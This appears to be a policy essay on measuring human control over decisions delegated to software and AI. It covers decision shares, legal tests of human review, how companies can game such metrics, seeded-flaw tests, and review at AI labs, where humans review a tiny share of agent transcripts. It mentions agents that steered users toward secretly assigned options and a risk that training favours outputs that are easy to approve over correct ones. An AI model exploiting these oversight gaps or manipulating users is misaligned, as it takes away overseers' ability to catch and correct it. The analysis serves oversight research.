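Suppose a company makes 10,000 purchases a month, worth $100 million in total. Managers decide on the 100 largest, which average $900,000 each, and software decides on the other 9,900, which average about $1,000 each. The managers' decision share is 1 percent by count and 90 percent by value.

The share by value is a much better measure of whether people still direct the company's spending. If software took over 90 of the 100 largest purchases, the share by value would fall from 90 percent to 9 percent, while the share by count would fall from 1 percent to 0.1 percent, a change that could easily go unnoticed among ordinary monthly changes.

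Now suppose that the 9,900 small decisions are loans to individuals, all decided by software. A refused loan of $1,000 may matter as much to the applicant as a $900,000 contract does to the company, but the 9,900 loan decisions would barely affect a measure weighted by money. Weighting by money would also count a rich household's mortgage more than a poor household's, which is hard to defend in a measure of people's influence over their own lives.

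Some consequential decisions have no price. Switching off a monitoring program costs nothing, so weighting by value would count it for less than an order for printer paper. A regulator could weight decisions by severity instead, but severity is a judgment, and the company usually knows more about the stakes than the regulator does. Publishing both the count and the value avoids the need to choose a single weight, and a large gap between them is useful information. In the purchasing example, the gap means that people still make the big decisions but have given up the small ones.

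### What counts as made or reviewed by a human

The three laws disagree most about how much human involvement is enough. Suppose a bank receives 1,000 loan applications, each with a score from a credit agency's software. In 600 cases, the score alone determines the decision. In 300, a loan officer decides but gives the score more weight than anything else. In the other 100, the officer decides and gives the score little weight.

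If a decision counts as non-human only when it is solely automated, as the text of Article 22 suggests, the human share is 40 percent. Part of the test in New York City's rules, applied here to lending, is whether the score outweighs every other criterion. It does in 900 cases, so the human share is 10 percent. Under Colorado's wording, the share is zero if even a minor score could change the result.

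Courts can also change which decisions count as automated. In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision when the lender draws strongly on it. For the bank above, that ruling lowers the human share under Article 22 from 40 percent to 10 percent, even though the bank works the same way as before.

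The line may move again, because the European Commission proposed in November 2025 to amend Article 22 as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups that opposes the change, describes it as a shift away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* later reported that a draft text from the member states had dropped the change. The member states agreed on a common position on October 21, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). They now have to negotiate with the European Parliament, according to White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. The existing wording applies until the two sides agree on a new law. A regulator that based a decision share on Article 22 would have to revise all its earlier figures each time the definition changed, or it could no longer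 compare one year with the next.

New York City's experience suggests what can happen when companies decide for themselves whether a human is sufficiently involved. Local Law 144 requires employers who use an automated hiring tool to commission a yearly bias audit, publish a summary and notify candidates. Under the city's rules, the law applies only if the tool's output is the sole criterion, outweighs every other criterion, or overrides a conclusion supported by other factors, including human judgment. An employer is therefore exempt if its recruiters give the interview slightly more weight than the score.

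*Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024) checked 391 employers and found published audits from 18 and notices to candidates from 13. In a December 2025 audit, New York's state comptroller criticized the city's enforcement. City officials had looked at 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the comptroller's auditors found at least 17 possible cases among the same companies.

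Some of the missing employers probably claimed human involvement, but the public record doesn't show how many. The public can't distinguish an employer that has no such tool from one that has a tool but says its recruiters decide, or from one that ignores the law, because none of them has to publish an explanation. Wright and colleagues similarly argue that a missing audit does not prove a violation, because employers have so much discretion over whether the law covers them. A floor on the decision share would need to remove that discretion, for example by requiring companies to report every consequential decision in which software produced a score and what the human did with that score.

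The report should also count decisions that humans make separately from decisions that they review. Someone who approves a finished proposal has less room to shape it than someone who starts from the problem. Review should count only if it is effective, meaning that the human would notice a bad decision and could change it. European data protection authorities' guidance on Article 22 of the GDPR similarly requires a reviewer with the authority and competence to change the decision, and rejects token involvement. A company's records can show whether reviewers have that authority, but experiments are needed to find out whether they notice bad decisions. One example is a seeded-flaw test, in which auditors secretly mix known bad cases into the reviewers' work.

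### Delegation inside AI companies

The best documented case of humans handing decisions to AI is the work of AI companies themselves. Pistillo and colleagues collect the companies' published figures on their use of agents in AI research and development. The figures for Anthropic imply human shares of decisions that range from very low to very high.

| Measure at Anthropic, 2026 | Reported figure | Human share it implies |
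|---|---|---|
| Code that Claude wrote, as a share of all code merged into the company's codebase (November) | Over 90% | Under 10% |
| Research and development work that Claude leads (August) | 26% | 74% |
| Research and development work that Claude does fully autonomously (August) | None in any area measured | 100% |
| Agent transcripts that humans review for safety | About 50 of 50–100 million a week | 0.0001% or less |

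The code figure has risen quickly. An earlier value comes from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, which reports that Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code merged in May 2026, up from the low single digits before February 2025. State of AI's *No, 80% of Anthropic's Engineers Haven't Moved to Agents* traces the figure to that source and corrects a widely shared post that had turned it into a claim about 80 percent of the engineers. A share of output is easy to misread as a share of people or of choices, but an engineer who lets Claude write all the code may still choose what to build and reject the result twice before accepting it.

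The 26 percent figure for work that Claude leads comes from Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, and 杨 gives the same number from the company's data. In February it was under 1 percent. Claude "leads" work if it completes most of a task from a general request while humans supervise, correct its course and approve the output. If "made or reviewed by a human" includes approval, even this work can count as human, and the rise from under 1 to 26 percent would not change the share of decisions that humans make or review. If only decisions that humans make count, the share fell by about a quarter in six months. The second reading captures what changed, since people plausibly stopped making many of the detailed choices.

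Anthropic doesn't publish the share of agent activity that humans review, so Pistillo and colleagues calculate it from other figures. The company's monitor flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, or one or two per thousand, which implies a weekly total of 50 to 100 million transcripts. Humans review about 50 of them, or between 0.00005 and 0.0001 percent. This estimate covers only the company's most-used internal platform.

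Pistillo and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's monitor escalated 0.001 to 0.01 percent of the company's coding sessions to people. IT Brief UK reports that OpenAI monitored tens of millions of sessions in five months, and that about 1,000 triggered alerts of moderate severity that went to human reviewers. These figures fit that range, since 1,000 is 0.01 percent of 10 million and 0.001 percent of 100 million. Many of the 1,000 were deliberate tests by OpenAI's staff, so the share of ordinary work that reached a reviewer was even smaller.

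Pistillo and colleagues summarize both companies' figures as showing that humans review less than 0.01 percent of agent activity. This is correct for dedicated safety review, in which staff look for signs that an agent is misbehaving, but it leaves out programmers who read code before accepting it. Such code review still takes a lot of time at Anthropic, where The Decoder reports that it has become the new bottleneck. The percentage is therefore good evidence that humans rarely check how agents behave while working, but not that they have stopped checking the work itself.

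Pistillo and colleagues find that humans at these companies still set the general direction of research and make the consequential go/no-go decisions. They also point to an Anthropic project in which agents designed every experiment and the only meaningful part left to a human was choosing the direction. Humans made almost none of that project's decisions by count, but they made the one that the rest depended on. This resembles the purchasing company's split of 1 percent by count and 90 percent by value, except that nobody can put a price on a research direction.

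Outsiders can't yet confirm most of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most extensive outside examination so far, according to Pistillo and colleagues. METR, which evaluates AI systems, was free to publish its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that the evidence could help competitors. Anthropic plans to bring in independent evaluators from several organizations, give them access comparable to that of its own risk teams, and have them monitor measures such as these. For a binding floor, the law would need to require a similar arrangement, since a company that can withhold the evidence can also hide that it has breached the floor.

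### Why ratios of human to AI activity mislead

Pistillo and colleagues distrust most of the available ratios. The share of code written by AI, for example, measures the quantity of work, and nobody knows how closely that tracks research progress. The ratios have also reached their limits or soon will, and the code share is nearly there. Their main objection is that AI systems now produce so much that any ratio between human and AI activity will be inflated and no longer reflect how much people have handed over to AI.

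Their example is OpenAI's solution of the Navier-Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. About 10,000 coordinated agents worked for 88 hours and produced 130 billion tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write). A person reading full time would need roughly 3,500 to 4,500 years to read them all. Measured in words, the human share of the project would be practically zero no matter how much influence the mathematicians had.

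The same thing happens with working time. OpenAI's research organization uses 5.7 workdays of agent effort for each workday of human labor, so the human share is about 15 percent. If the company doubled the number of agents and had the new ones run only routine tests, the share would drop to about 8 percent, even though humans would still make all the decisions they made before.

More output does not necessarily mean more results either. METR (2026) asks how much more research value a researcher creates by producing eight times as much code, and considers whether some of the code adds none, for example because writing it with AI is fun. METR also cites Anthropic's estimate that its research sped up by well under a factor of two overall. The speedup is smaller than the increase in code partly because research depends on computing power as well as labor. A decision share that weighted decisions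 by lines of code would therefore exaggerate the loss of human influence.

Pistillo and colleagues nevertheless put several of these ratios at the front of their report, and the objection applies to some more than others. The 26 percent figure is based on who leads the work. Unlike a count of words or workdays, it does not change merely because agents write more per task, as long as the list of tasks and their weights stay fixed.

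It has a different weakness, because an average can hide areas where humans have no part. If 100 lines of research have 100 tasks each and AI leads 26 tasks in every line, people lead the other 74 and can see what is happening everywhere. If AI instead leads every task in 26 lines and none in the rest, the average is also 26 percent, but AI leads the research in those 26 lines from start to finish. Pistillo and colleagues therefore want companies to report the level of automation for each type of task and flag every line of research in which AI leads all the tasks. The same precaution makes sense for a whole economy, where a national decision share of 74 percent could mean that humans are involved almost everywhere, or that they have no part in banking and logistics.

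### Splitting, bundling and relabeling

A company that must meet a minimum decision share can change the figure without changing who decides. The purchasing company from earlier starts with a decision share of 1 percent by count and 90 percent by value. Only the last two rows of the table involve a change in the actual choices.

| Change | Share by count | Share by value |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 90% |
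| Splitting: managers approve each large purchase in ten stages, and each stage counts | 9% | 90% |
| Bundling: every 100 automated purchases count as one decision | 50% | 90% |
| Relabeling: 9,800 automated purchases become "routine processing" and drop out of the count | 50% | 99.9% |
| Relabeling: a clerk signs the automated purchases in batches, and all of them count as reviewed | 100% | 100% |
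| Software takes over 90 of the 100 largest purchases | 0.1% | 9% |
| Software takes over 90 of the 100 largest, and its purchases count as 30 daily batches | 25% | 9% |

The share by count is easier to change than the share by value. In the last row, managers have lost most of their power over spending, but the share by count is 25 times as high as at the start. The share by count can also fall when managers have lost no power. If the software began to order supplies every three days instead of once a month, it would make 99,000 smaller purchases for the same money, and the share by count would drop to 0.1 percent. The share by count is also 0.1 percent when software takes over nearly all the large purchases, and only the share by value distinguishes the two cases.

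Splitting or bundling decisions doesn't change the share by value as long as the pieces add up to the original price. A careless rule might instead count each of the ten approval stages at the full $900,000. The managers' purchases would then appear to be worth $900 million, and the human share would rise to 98.9 percent. The company can also raise the share by choosing which prices to record. Suppose the automated purchases are one-year subscriptions that cost $10 million for the full year. If the company records only one month's cost, their value falls to about $0.8 million and the human share rises to 99 percent.

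A company can also get around a rule that covers only consequential decisions by splitting large purchases into ones below the cutoff. Suppose the rule covers only purchases of $500,000 or more, and humans make all 100 of those at first, so the human share is 100 percent. The company then lets software make 50 of them and has it split each $900,000 order into two of $450,000. Humans make all 50 purchases that remain above the cutoff, so their share is still 100 percent by count and by value. Across all purchases, the human share by value has fallen to 45 percent.

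Procurement law has long dealt with this last trick. EU rules forbid public bodies to subdivide a purchase to stay below the value at which they must invite competing bids. A regulator could likewise add up related orders before applying the cutoff, and could fix the unit and the method of valuation in advance so that companies cannot adjust them later. That would stop most splitting and bundling, but the clerk's signature would still make 9,900 automated purchases count as reviewed under any unit and any weighting, unless the regulator also checks whether the clerk would ever refuse one.

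## Testing whether human review is real

A clerk who signs automated purchases in batches can give a company a perfect decision share without ever refusing one. A regulator who wants to know what the signatures are worth has to ask how many decisions reach a reviewer, how often the reviewer notices a flaw, and how often a reviewer who notices one can change the outcome. Effective review is the product of the three:

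E = r × n × c

Here r is the share of decisions that humans review, n is the chance that a reviewer notices the flaw in a flawed decision, and c is the chance that a reviewer who has noticed it can change the outcome. Suppose a company reports that humans review 90 percent of its decisions. If reviewers notice 30 percent of the flaws and can act on half of those, then out of 1,000 flawed decisions, 900 are reviewed, 270 are recognized as flawed, and 135 are corrected, so E is 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.5, or 13.5 percent. This assumes that flawed decisions are as likely as sound ones to be reviewed. A company that sends its riskiest cases to humans corrects a larger share of flawed decisions than the formula gives, and one that sends the easy cases corrects a smaller share.

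Reviewing every decision would raise E only from 13.5 to 15 percent, while doubling the chance of noticing a flaw would raise it to 27 percent. But r, the share of decisions reviewed, is the easiest of the three factors to measure and increase, so a rule that only requires a high r will mostly lead reviewers to sign off on more decisions without getting better at noticing flaws.

Company-wide averages can also mislead. Suppose one department's reviewers notice 60 percent of flaws but have no authority to change anything, and another's have full authority but notice nothing. If the departments are the same size, the average chance of noticing a flaw is 30 percent and of changing the outcome is 50 percent, so the formula again gives 13.5 percent, even though neither department corrects any flaws. A regulator has to calculate E separately for each department and type of decision before averaging.

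Formal authority is weak evidence about c. Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, warn against treating an available takeover button as proof of effective control. A reviewer with such a button may see the case only after the money has been paid out, or may have a supervisor who reverses every objection. Records of past objections and their outcomes would reveal this.

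### Time per case

The easiest way to test whether review is real is to measure how long it takes. Over two months in 2022, doctors at Cigna, one of the largest American health insurers, denied more than 300,000 claims, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, according to internal documents that ProPublica reviewed with The Capitol Forum. Cigna's PxDx system compares the diagnosis on a claim with a list of tests and procedures that Cigna accepts for it. If they don't match, the claim goes to a company doctor, who signs the denials in batches. One former Cigna doctor said that signing 50 took about ten seconds. Many states require a doctor to review a claim before an insurer denies it on medical grounds.

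At 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 denials take 100 hours to review. Giving each one five minutes would have taken 25,000 hours, or roughly 78 doctors working full time for the two months. A simple count would record all of these denials as reviewed by humans. But if the doctors never opened the patient's file, as former employees said, they had almost no chance of noticing a mistake, even if they had the power to correct it.

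Cigna disputes this account. It told ProPublica it was incorrect to say that PxDx let doctors reject claims without examining them, but declined to give details. It also says that the process speeds up payment for common, relatively cheap tests, and that it uses neither AI nor an algorithm. The count and the average time are still strong evidence, because they come from the company's own records. A former Cigna executive and his team compiled the list of which diagnoses justify which tests, so people did set the general rule, even if they didn't really review individual cases.

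In March 2025, a federal judge in California allowed part of a class action over PxDx to continue. Cigna had argued that its doctors controlled PxDx, and that this satisfied a health plan's requirement that a medical director decide what is medically necessary. The judge replied that this reading would let an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button", and that this conflicts with the plan's plain language (Hilton, 2025, *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit*). He dismissed other claims, including those for wrongful denial of benefits, because the patients had not identified the plan terms that entitled them to payment, Courthouse News reports. At this stage a court assumes that the plaintiffs' allegations are true, so the ruling does not establish how the doctors worked. The two sides were still questioning Cigna's witnesses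 in August 2026, according to the *Joint Stipulation and Proposed Order to Extend Deadlines* (U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California, 2026).

The judge also found that three of the patients could not sue over PxDx, because a Cigna medical officer stated that their claims had never gone through it. These patients had wrongly assumed that Cigna used PxDx to deny their claims. Patients can't tell from a denial how the insurer reviewed the claim, so a regulator needs the insurer's logs to check.

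Review time can show that a review was too short, but not that a longer one was careful. Nobody can read a medical file in 1.2 seconds, but a file that stays open for ten minutes may have been left unattended. Changes in review time are more informative than any fixed minimum. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, suggest watching for review times that fall while approval rates stay the same, and for reviews that take no longer when the work becomes more complex. Either pattern can have an innocent explanation, such as better software for displaying the case, so each is a reason to look closer.

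### Override rates

The override rate is the share of AI recommendations that reviewers reject. A very low rate may mean the AI is good or the reviewers are passive. The three offices below each handle 1,000 recommendations and have the same override rate.

| Office | Wrong recommendations | Wrong ones that reviewers reject | Sound ones that reviewers reject | Override rate | Wrong decisions that remain |
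|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good AI, alert reviewers | 50 | 50 | 0 | 5% | 0 |
| Poor AI, passive reviewers | 200 | 50 | 0 | 5% | 150 |
| Very good AI, erratic reviewers | 10 | 0 | 50 | 5% | 60 |

Spanish police override VioGén, a program that predicts repeated domestic violence, in about 5 percent of cases. An officer enters the victim's answers to a series of questions, and the software produces a score from no risk to extreme risk. The score determines the protection she gets, which ranges from occasional discreet checks to an alarm button and closer police attention. Officers can raise the score by hand, but a 2014 study cited in AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* found that they kept it in 95 percent of cases. *Auditing the use of AI to assess risk. The case of Viogén*, by the auditing organization Eticas, gives the same figure and concludes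 that the decision is in effect left to an algorithm. Officials also gave a figure of about 95 percent in a report that ran in The Star as *An algorithm told police she was safe then her husband killed her* (2024). All three sources may rely on the 2014 study, so their agreement adds little confidence.

The Star's report also shows that the scores often underestimate danger. About 8 percent of women with a negligible-risk score and 14 percent with a low-risk score reported further harm. In a judicial review of 98 killings of women whom VioGén had assessed, 55 had a negligible or low score. The Spanish government announced a major overhaul of the program in January 2025, according to The New York Times' *Spain overhauls domestic violence system after criticism* (2025).

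These figures are serious evidence against relying on the score alone, but they don't prove that the officers were passive. Perhaps the warning signs were missing from the file, and an attentive officer would have agreed with the software. To find out, auditors could give experienced officers a random sample of files without the scores, then compare the officers' ratings with the software's and with what later happened to the women. If the experienced officers rated many of the 55 victims as high-risk, the 95 percent figure would suggest that the original officers had deferred to the software.

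From 2014 until 2019, Poland's employment offices used software to sort unemployed people into three profiles, which determined the help they could get. Clerks could change the profile but reportedly did so in fewer than 1 in 100 cases. A rate this low suggests that the clerks mostly entered data and passed on the result. But without an independent assessment of the same people, nobody can say how many of the other profiles a careful clerk would have changed.

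One remedy that Mitchell and colleagues list is for reviewers to write down their own decision before they see the AI's, which would also make override rates much easier to interpret. Suppose reviewers disagree with the AI in 20 percent of cases at first, but override it in only 5 percent after seeing its recommendation. They then defer to the AI in at least three-quarters of their disagreements. They may be right to, if the AI is more accurate than they are, but the regulator can distinguish people who changed their minds from people who never had a view. Doing this for every case would use up most of the time the AI saves, so a random sample is more realistic.

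AI recommendations can strongly influence people's choices. Pistillo and colleagues cite a trial in which people's AI agents were secretly assigned an option to favor, and people chose that option 86 percent of the time. A regulator using a similar test would also need to know how often people choose that option unaided, since a result of 86 percent would show a large effect if the unaided rate were 50 percent but very little if it were 85 percent.

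### Seeded-flaw tests

Seeded-flaw tests directly measure how well reviewers notice bad cases, because the auditors know which cases are bad and can count how many the reviewers catch. For example, auditors might secretly add 200 loan refusals based on the wrong applicant's income. If the loan officers catch 60, their detection rate is 30 percent, with a margin of error of about six percentage points either way. With only 20 seeded refusals, the margin would be about 20 points, too wide to tell a fairly good team from a poor one.

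Pistillo and colleagues point to two American precedents. The Transportation Security Administration projects images of fictitious weapons onto airport screeners' X-ray screens during live work and records how often the screeners spot them. The screeners don't know in advance which bags are tests. Clinical laboratories must process test samples alongside real patient samples, without being told the correct results, and face sanctions if they fail to take part properly. They are supposed to handle the test samples like any others, but they generally know which ones are tests because an outside program ships them, so the results mainly show whether staff can do the work. The airport version is therefore the better model for measuring everyday attention.

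Pistillo and colleagues caution that seeded-flaw tests plausibly overstate real detection, because reviewers who suspect a test pay more attention than usual. Suppose reviewers catch 80 percent of the flaws they suspect are planted and 30 percent of all others. If they recognize half of the planted cases, the test will show a detection rate of 55 percent. In the example at the start of this section, effective review would then appear to be almost 25 percent, when it is still 13.5 percent. Reviewers can easily recognize planted cases that arrive every March, share a typing style or contain far more blatant mistakes than real ones. Reviewers also learn to expect flaws if planted cases are too frequent, for example if one case in 20 is planted while real flaws turn up once in 1,000 cases.

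Besides the detection rate, auditors should track the false-alarm rate, meaning how often reviewers reject sound decisions. A reviewer who rejected every loan refusal would catch all 200 planted ones but would be useless as a check.

The tests can only contain flaws that somebody thought of. Auditors can easily enter a wrong income or leave out a document, but it is much harder to plant a subtly bad research plan or a lending policy that will slowly exclude one neighborhood. A team that catches 90 percent of the simple errors may catch very few of the subtle ones. Auditors must also ensure that no applicant ever receives a refusal they invented.

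Auditors can measure the whole product at once by planting flaws among all decisions, not only those that reach a reviewer. They let each flawed case run until just before it takes effect, then check whether anyone has changed the outcome. This also tests reviewers' authority, because an objection that the company ignores counts as a failure.

Pistillo and colleagues propose a similar end-to-end test for companies that build advanced AI, where AI monitors check the work before any human does. Their measure is the share of seeded flaws that get past both. This is a good measure of safety, but it can stay almost level while human review disappears, so judging human influence requires separate catch rates for the monitors and the humans. Suppose the monitors catch 90 percent of the flaws and humans catch 30 percent of the rest, so 7 percent get through. If the humans stopped noticing anything,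 10 percent would get through, but a slightly better monitor could cancel that rise.

According to Pistillo and colleagues, nobody has published such a test of the human reviewers at these companies, but their organization, Apollo Research, has tested the automated monitors of Anthropic and OpenAI with seeded failures. Anthropic says it did not extensively evaluate its human review step, and OpenAI lists reliability standards for human reviewers as future work.

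### From flag to remedy

Human review prevents harm only if someone acts on it in time. Pistillo and colleagues propose measuring the total delay from an AI agent's action to the remedy, in three parts: the time until a monitor flags the action, the time until a person begins to review it, and the time until the company fixes the problem. In an incident that OpenAI disclosed, a monitor flagged the action after 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. Staff stopped the agent's run two and a half hours after that. OpenAI could accurately have reported a three-minute response time, even though nearly all of the delay came after the review began.

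Delays in other fields are far longer. Cigna refused to pay for a $350 blood test for one of the patients in ProPublica's report. He appealed and lost, then went to an outside reviewer, who ruled seven months after the test that it was justified. Cigna expected only 5 percent of patients to appeal a PxDx denial. Time to a remedy can be measured only for people who seek one, so an average over successful appeals would leave out nearly everyone who was wrongly denied. For the same reason, a company could shorten its average by flagging less, or by closing flags without acting on them. Pistillo and colleagues want companies to report separately the flags that AI agents resolve without a human.

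Limited capacity makes delays much worse in an emergency. Pistillo and colleagues consider an incident that produces 5,000 flags. At the 50 or so a week that Anthropic's staff review, clearing them would take about 100 weeks, or nearly two years, and that assumes no new flags arrive. In general, a backlog of B flags takes

T = B / (μ − λ)

weeks to clear, where μ is how many flags the team can handle in a week and λ is how many new ones need its attention. If 40 new flags a week also need review, the same team gains only ten a week on the backlog and needs 500 weeks. If 50 or more arrive, it never catches up.

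Anthropic's staff now review 50 flags a week after software has filtered them, and may be able to review many more. Pistillo and colleagues accept that reviewers could speed up in an emergency, but doubt that they could speed up enough. Clearing 5,000 flags in a week would take a hundred times the usual pace. Hiring enough reviewers would take too long, and reviewing each case in a hundredth of the time would leave little chance of noticing anything. A regulator could ask for a drill in which auditors send a sudden batch of flags and measure how the delay and the detection rate change.

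Companies also have a reason to keep human review cursory. Pistillo and colleagues report Anthropic's figure that sessions with Claude spend about 80 percent of their time waiting for human input, and careful reading makes that wait longer.

### Code review at a firm that doubled its output

The best field data on review under pressure come from programming. In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) analyzed 196,212 pull requests (proposed code changes that colleagues can review before they take effect) and the records of who reviewed them. The study followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the chief technology officer asked staff to use AI to double the number of pull requests completed per engineer within a year. The company reached that target in the tenth month.

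| Measure | At the start | At the end |
|---|---|---|
| Volume of pull requests (early 2025 = 1) | 1 | 3.1 |
| Number of developers who review (early 2025 = 1) | 1 | 1.5 |
| Pull requests per reviewer (early 2025 = 1) | 1 | 2.0 |
| Share with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a written human comment | 39% | 21% |
| Share that a human approved without comment | About 50% | About 50% |
| Share with an automated review | About 19% | About 84% |

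Humans did more review work even though the shares fell. For every 100 pull requests at the start, there were roughly 310 at the end. Humans reviewed about 211 of these, up from 89, and commented on about 65, up from 39. The number that no human reviewed rose about ninefold, from 11 to 99. The company would therefore look much better against a floor on the amount of human review, but much worse against a floor on the share. The share is the better guide to influence here, because the unreviewed changes also end up in the product.

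He and colleagues compared pull requests by the same author in the same month, adjusting for size, and found that those labeled as AI-written were no less likely to get a human review. They received about 9 percent more human comments and took about 20 percent longer from first review to completion. The decline in review therefore seems to have come from the volume of work and a change in policy, rather than from reviewers approving AI-written code without scrutiny. Late in the period, the company began to let software approve some changes. The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change did not rise, and neither did quick bug fixes.

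Nobody seeded flaws at this company, so the study measures how much reviewers did, not how much they caught. A reviewer may read carefully and approve without commenting, or comment only on a variable's name. Reversals are a coarse measure of quality, and He and colleagues say they can miss defects, outages and code that becomes hard to maintain. Coverage fell from 89 to 68 percent, so reviewers would have had to become about 31 percent better at noticing and correcting flaws to keep effective review steady. That seems unlikely, because each had twice as much to read and the share of reviews with comments was falling. The automated reviewers may have made up the difference in quality, but they could not replace the lost human influence.

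The company provided AI tools without budget limits and had many new projects, so its experience may not be typical. Public code shows a related but less uniform pattern. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined projects from 224 organizations that publish AI software. Someone other than the author reviewed about 80 percent of pull requests with no trace of AI, and this share hardly changed after coding agents arrived. For pull requests with traces of AI, the share was typically about eight percentage points lower. This gap vanished when the analysis weighted by contributor, which suggests that it reflects both who uses AI most and how colleagues treat AI-written code. Among contributors the paper calls fleet operators, the share was already only about 50 percent in early 2024, before any detectable AI use, and it later fell below 30 percent. A regulator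 who compared AI users with everyone else would therefore blame AI for a gap that partly existed already.

In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), developers describe the strain in similar terms. They report that larger and more numerous pull requests lead to fatigue and to shallow or skipped reviews. Those who used AI to help with reviewing did not find it easier to keep up. Some companies have given up on human review. The software company StrongDM, for example, instructs its agents that humans must not review the code.

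### How overseeing AI wears down reviewers

Tired reviewers can recover with rest, but Mitchell and colleagues argue that there is also a slower loss, in which "oversight degrades the overseer". Good oversight takes critical judgement, knowledge of the task and a current picture of what the system is doing, all of which people maintain mainly by doing the work themselves. Once an AI agent does the work, their skills fade, and because most of the steps they approve are fine, they stop paying close attention. When a serious failure occasionally occurs, the reviewer is out of practice and has lost track of what the agent was doing. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in 1983 as an irony of automation, because a more capable system leaves its operators less able to step in when it fails.

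The loss could also be self-reinforcing. Developers often treat users' approval as a sign that an AI system did well, and train later versions on it. Mitchell and colleagues warn that if tired reviewers approve whatever reads smoothly, training will favor work that is easy to approve over work that is correct.

In the formula, the loss lowers n but does not change r. If the chance of noticing a flaw fell from 30 to 20 percent over two years, effective review would fall from 13.5 to 9 percent, and the company would still report that humans reviewed 90 percent of its decisions. A single seeded-flaw test at launch would miss this decline, so the tests have to be repeated.

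The size of the loss is uncertain. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* is a position paper that gathers other people's research and does not measure reviewers itself. Some of that research is directly relevant, such as work showing that experienced developers assume an agent will do what its plan describes, or that code is correct if it passes its tests. Other research is less relevant, such as early evidence of reduced brain connectivity in people who used AI to write essays. Much of the rest is developers' own accounts of boredom and lost concentration. A direct test would follow two groups of reviewers for a year or more. One group would only oversee AI, while the other would also keep doing the work by hand. Every few months, both groups would review work seeded with the same flaws.

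Mitchell and colleagues propose six kinds of remedy. Most of them also leave a trace that an auditor could use.

| Kind of remedy | Examples from Mitchell and colleagues | What an auditor could check |
|---|---|---|
| Deliberate friction | Reviewers record their own view first, or state what evidence would change their mind | How often the first view and the final decision differ |
| Choice of what to review | Agents act alone within set limits; reviewers see related actions together | Approvals per reviewer per day |
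| Monitoring of reviewers | Tracking review times, overrides and requests for information; planted errors | Detection rate over time |
| Training | Regular work without AI; practice in judging AI output | Results on unaided tasks |
| Workload | Breaks, rotation between tasks, shared shifts | Detection early and late in a shift |
| Role design | Reviewers who know the subject and gain nothing from approval | Pay rules and performance targets |

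Cigna did nearly the opposite of the last remedy. According to ProPublica, its medical directors received a monthly scorecard showing how fast they had cleared PxDx cases. A regulator who found such a scorecard would learn a good deal about the quality of review before testing any reviewers.

One objection is that people will adapt, as they learned to judge search results. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns results for a person to evaluate, while an agent takes a series of actions that the person has to follow and authorize as they happen. They add that AI is improving faster than people can adjust to it. Agents do differ from search engines in this way, but that doesn't rule out adaptation. Reviewers who see thousands of AI mistakes may well get better at spotting the common ones, even as they get worse at doing the job alone. Planting both familiar and unfamiliar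 flaws in the work they review would show whether that happens.

Others argue that better explanations and logs will solve the problem. Mitchell and colleagues agree that these help, but point out that people rarely read them closely and that a fluent explanation can increase misplaced trust. Designs that discourage people from relying too much on AI may also be unpopular, since early evidence suggests that users like these systems less.

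Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that monitoring reviewers has dangers. It is a form of workplace surveillance, and managers could use the data to judge staff rather than to improve review. Reviewers who know that their override rate counts can reject a few harmless cases a day to look alert. Mitchell and colleagues suggest responding to missed planted errors with a break, a change of task or retraining, which gives reviewers less reason to look only for planted errors and ignore everything else.

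Having staff regularly work without AI is probably the most expensive remedy, because it gives up some of the time that automation saved. If a hospital has its radiologists read one scan in ten unaided, those readings take longer. But they keep the radiologists in practice and give the hospital a record of how well they perform alone. Without that record, the hospital could not tell whether a low override rate reflects good software or lost skill.

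## Using the labor share as a measure of influence

The labor share is the fraction of income or output that people receive for their work. It is already measured for whole countries, and every quarter for the United States, whereas auditors have to test human review one company at a time. The argument for setting a minimum labor share is that if people receive much of an economy's income for their work, the economy probably still depends on that work, and so their wishes have to be taken into account. But published estimates of the current American labor share differ by more than 15 percentage points, and a company or government can raise the labor share without giving anyone more influence.

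### How to compute it

The labor share is W/Y, where W is what people earn from work and Y is total income. Both are hard to measure. *Perspectives on the Labor Share* (Karabarbounis, 2023) surveys the research and breaks down the US national accounts for 2019. Employees received $11.4 trillion in pay and benefits, and gross domestic product (GDP) was $21.5 trillion, which gives a labor share of 53 percent, though three items could change that result.

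Taxes on production, such as sales taxes and import duties, came to about $1.5 trillion after subtracting subsidies. The government collects this money before anyone earns it as a worker or an owner. Karabarbounis divides it between labor and capital in the same proportion as other income, which gives the same labor share as leaving it out.

The self-employed earned another $1.6 trillion, which mixes pay for their work with a return on their property. Suppose an Uber driver makes $200 after expenses in a ten-hour day. If we assume the driver earns the same wage as employed drivers, say $15 an hour, $150 is labor income and the other $50 is a return on the car. If we assume instead that labor's share of the driver's income is the same as at companies that employ drivers, say 60 percent, $120 is labor income. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS), which publishes the official American labor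 share, assumes equal wages. Karabarbounis prefers to assume equal shares, partly because many people value being their own boss and may accept lower earnings for it.

Depreciation, the wear and aging of buildings, machines and software, took $3.5 trillion. Leaving it out gives the labor share of net income.

| Definition, United States, 2019 | Income counted | Labor share |
|---|---|---|
| Employees' pay as a share of GDP | $21.5 trillion | 53% |
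| Leaving out production taxes and self-employed income | $18.5 trillion | 62% |
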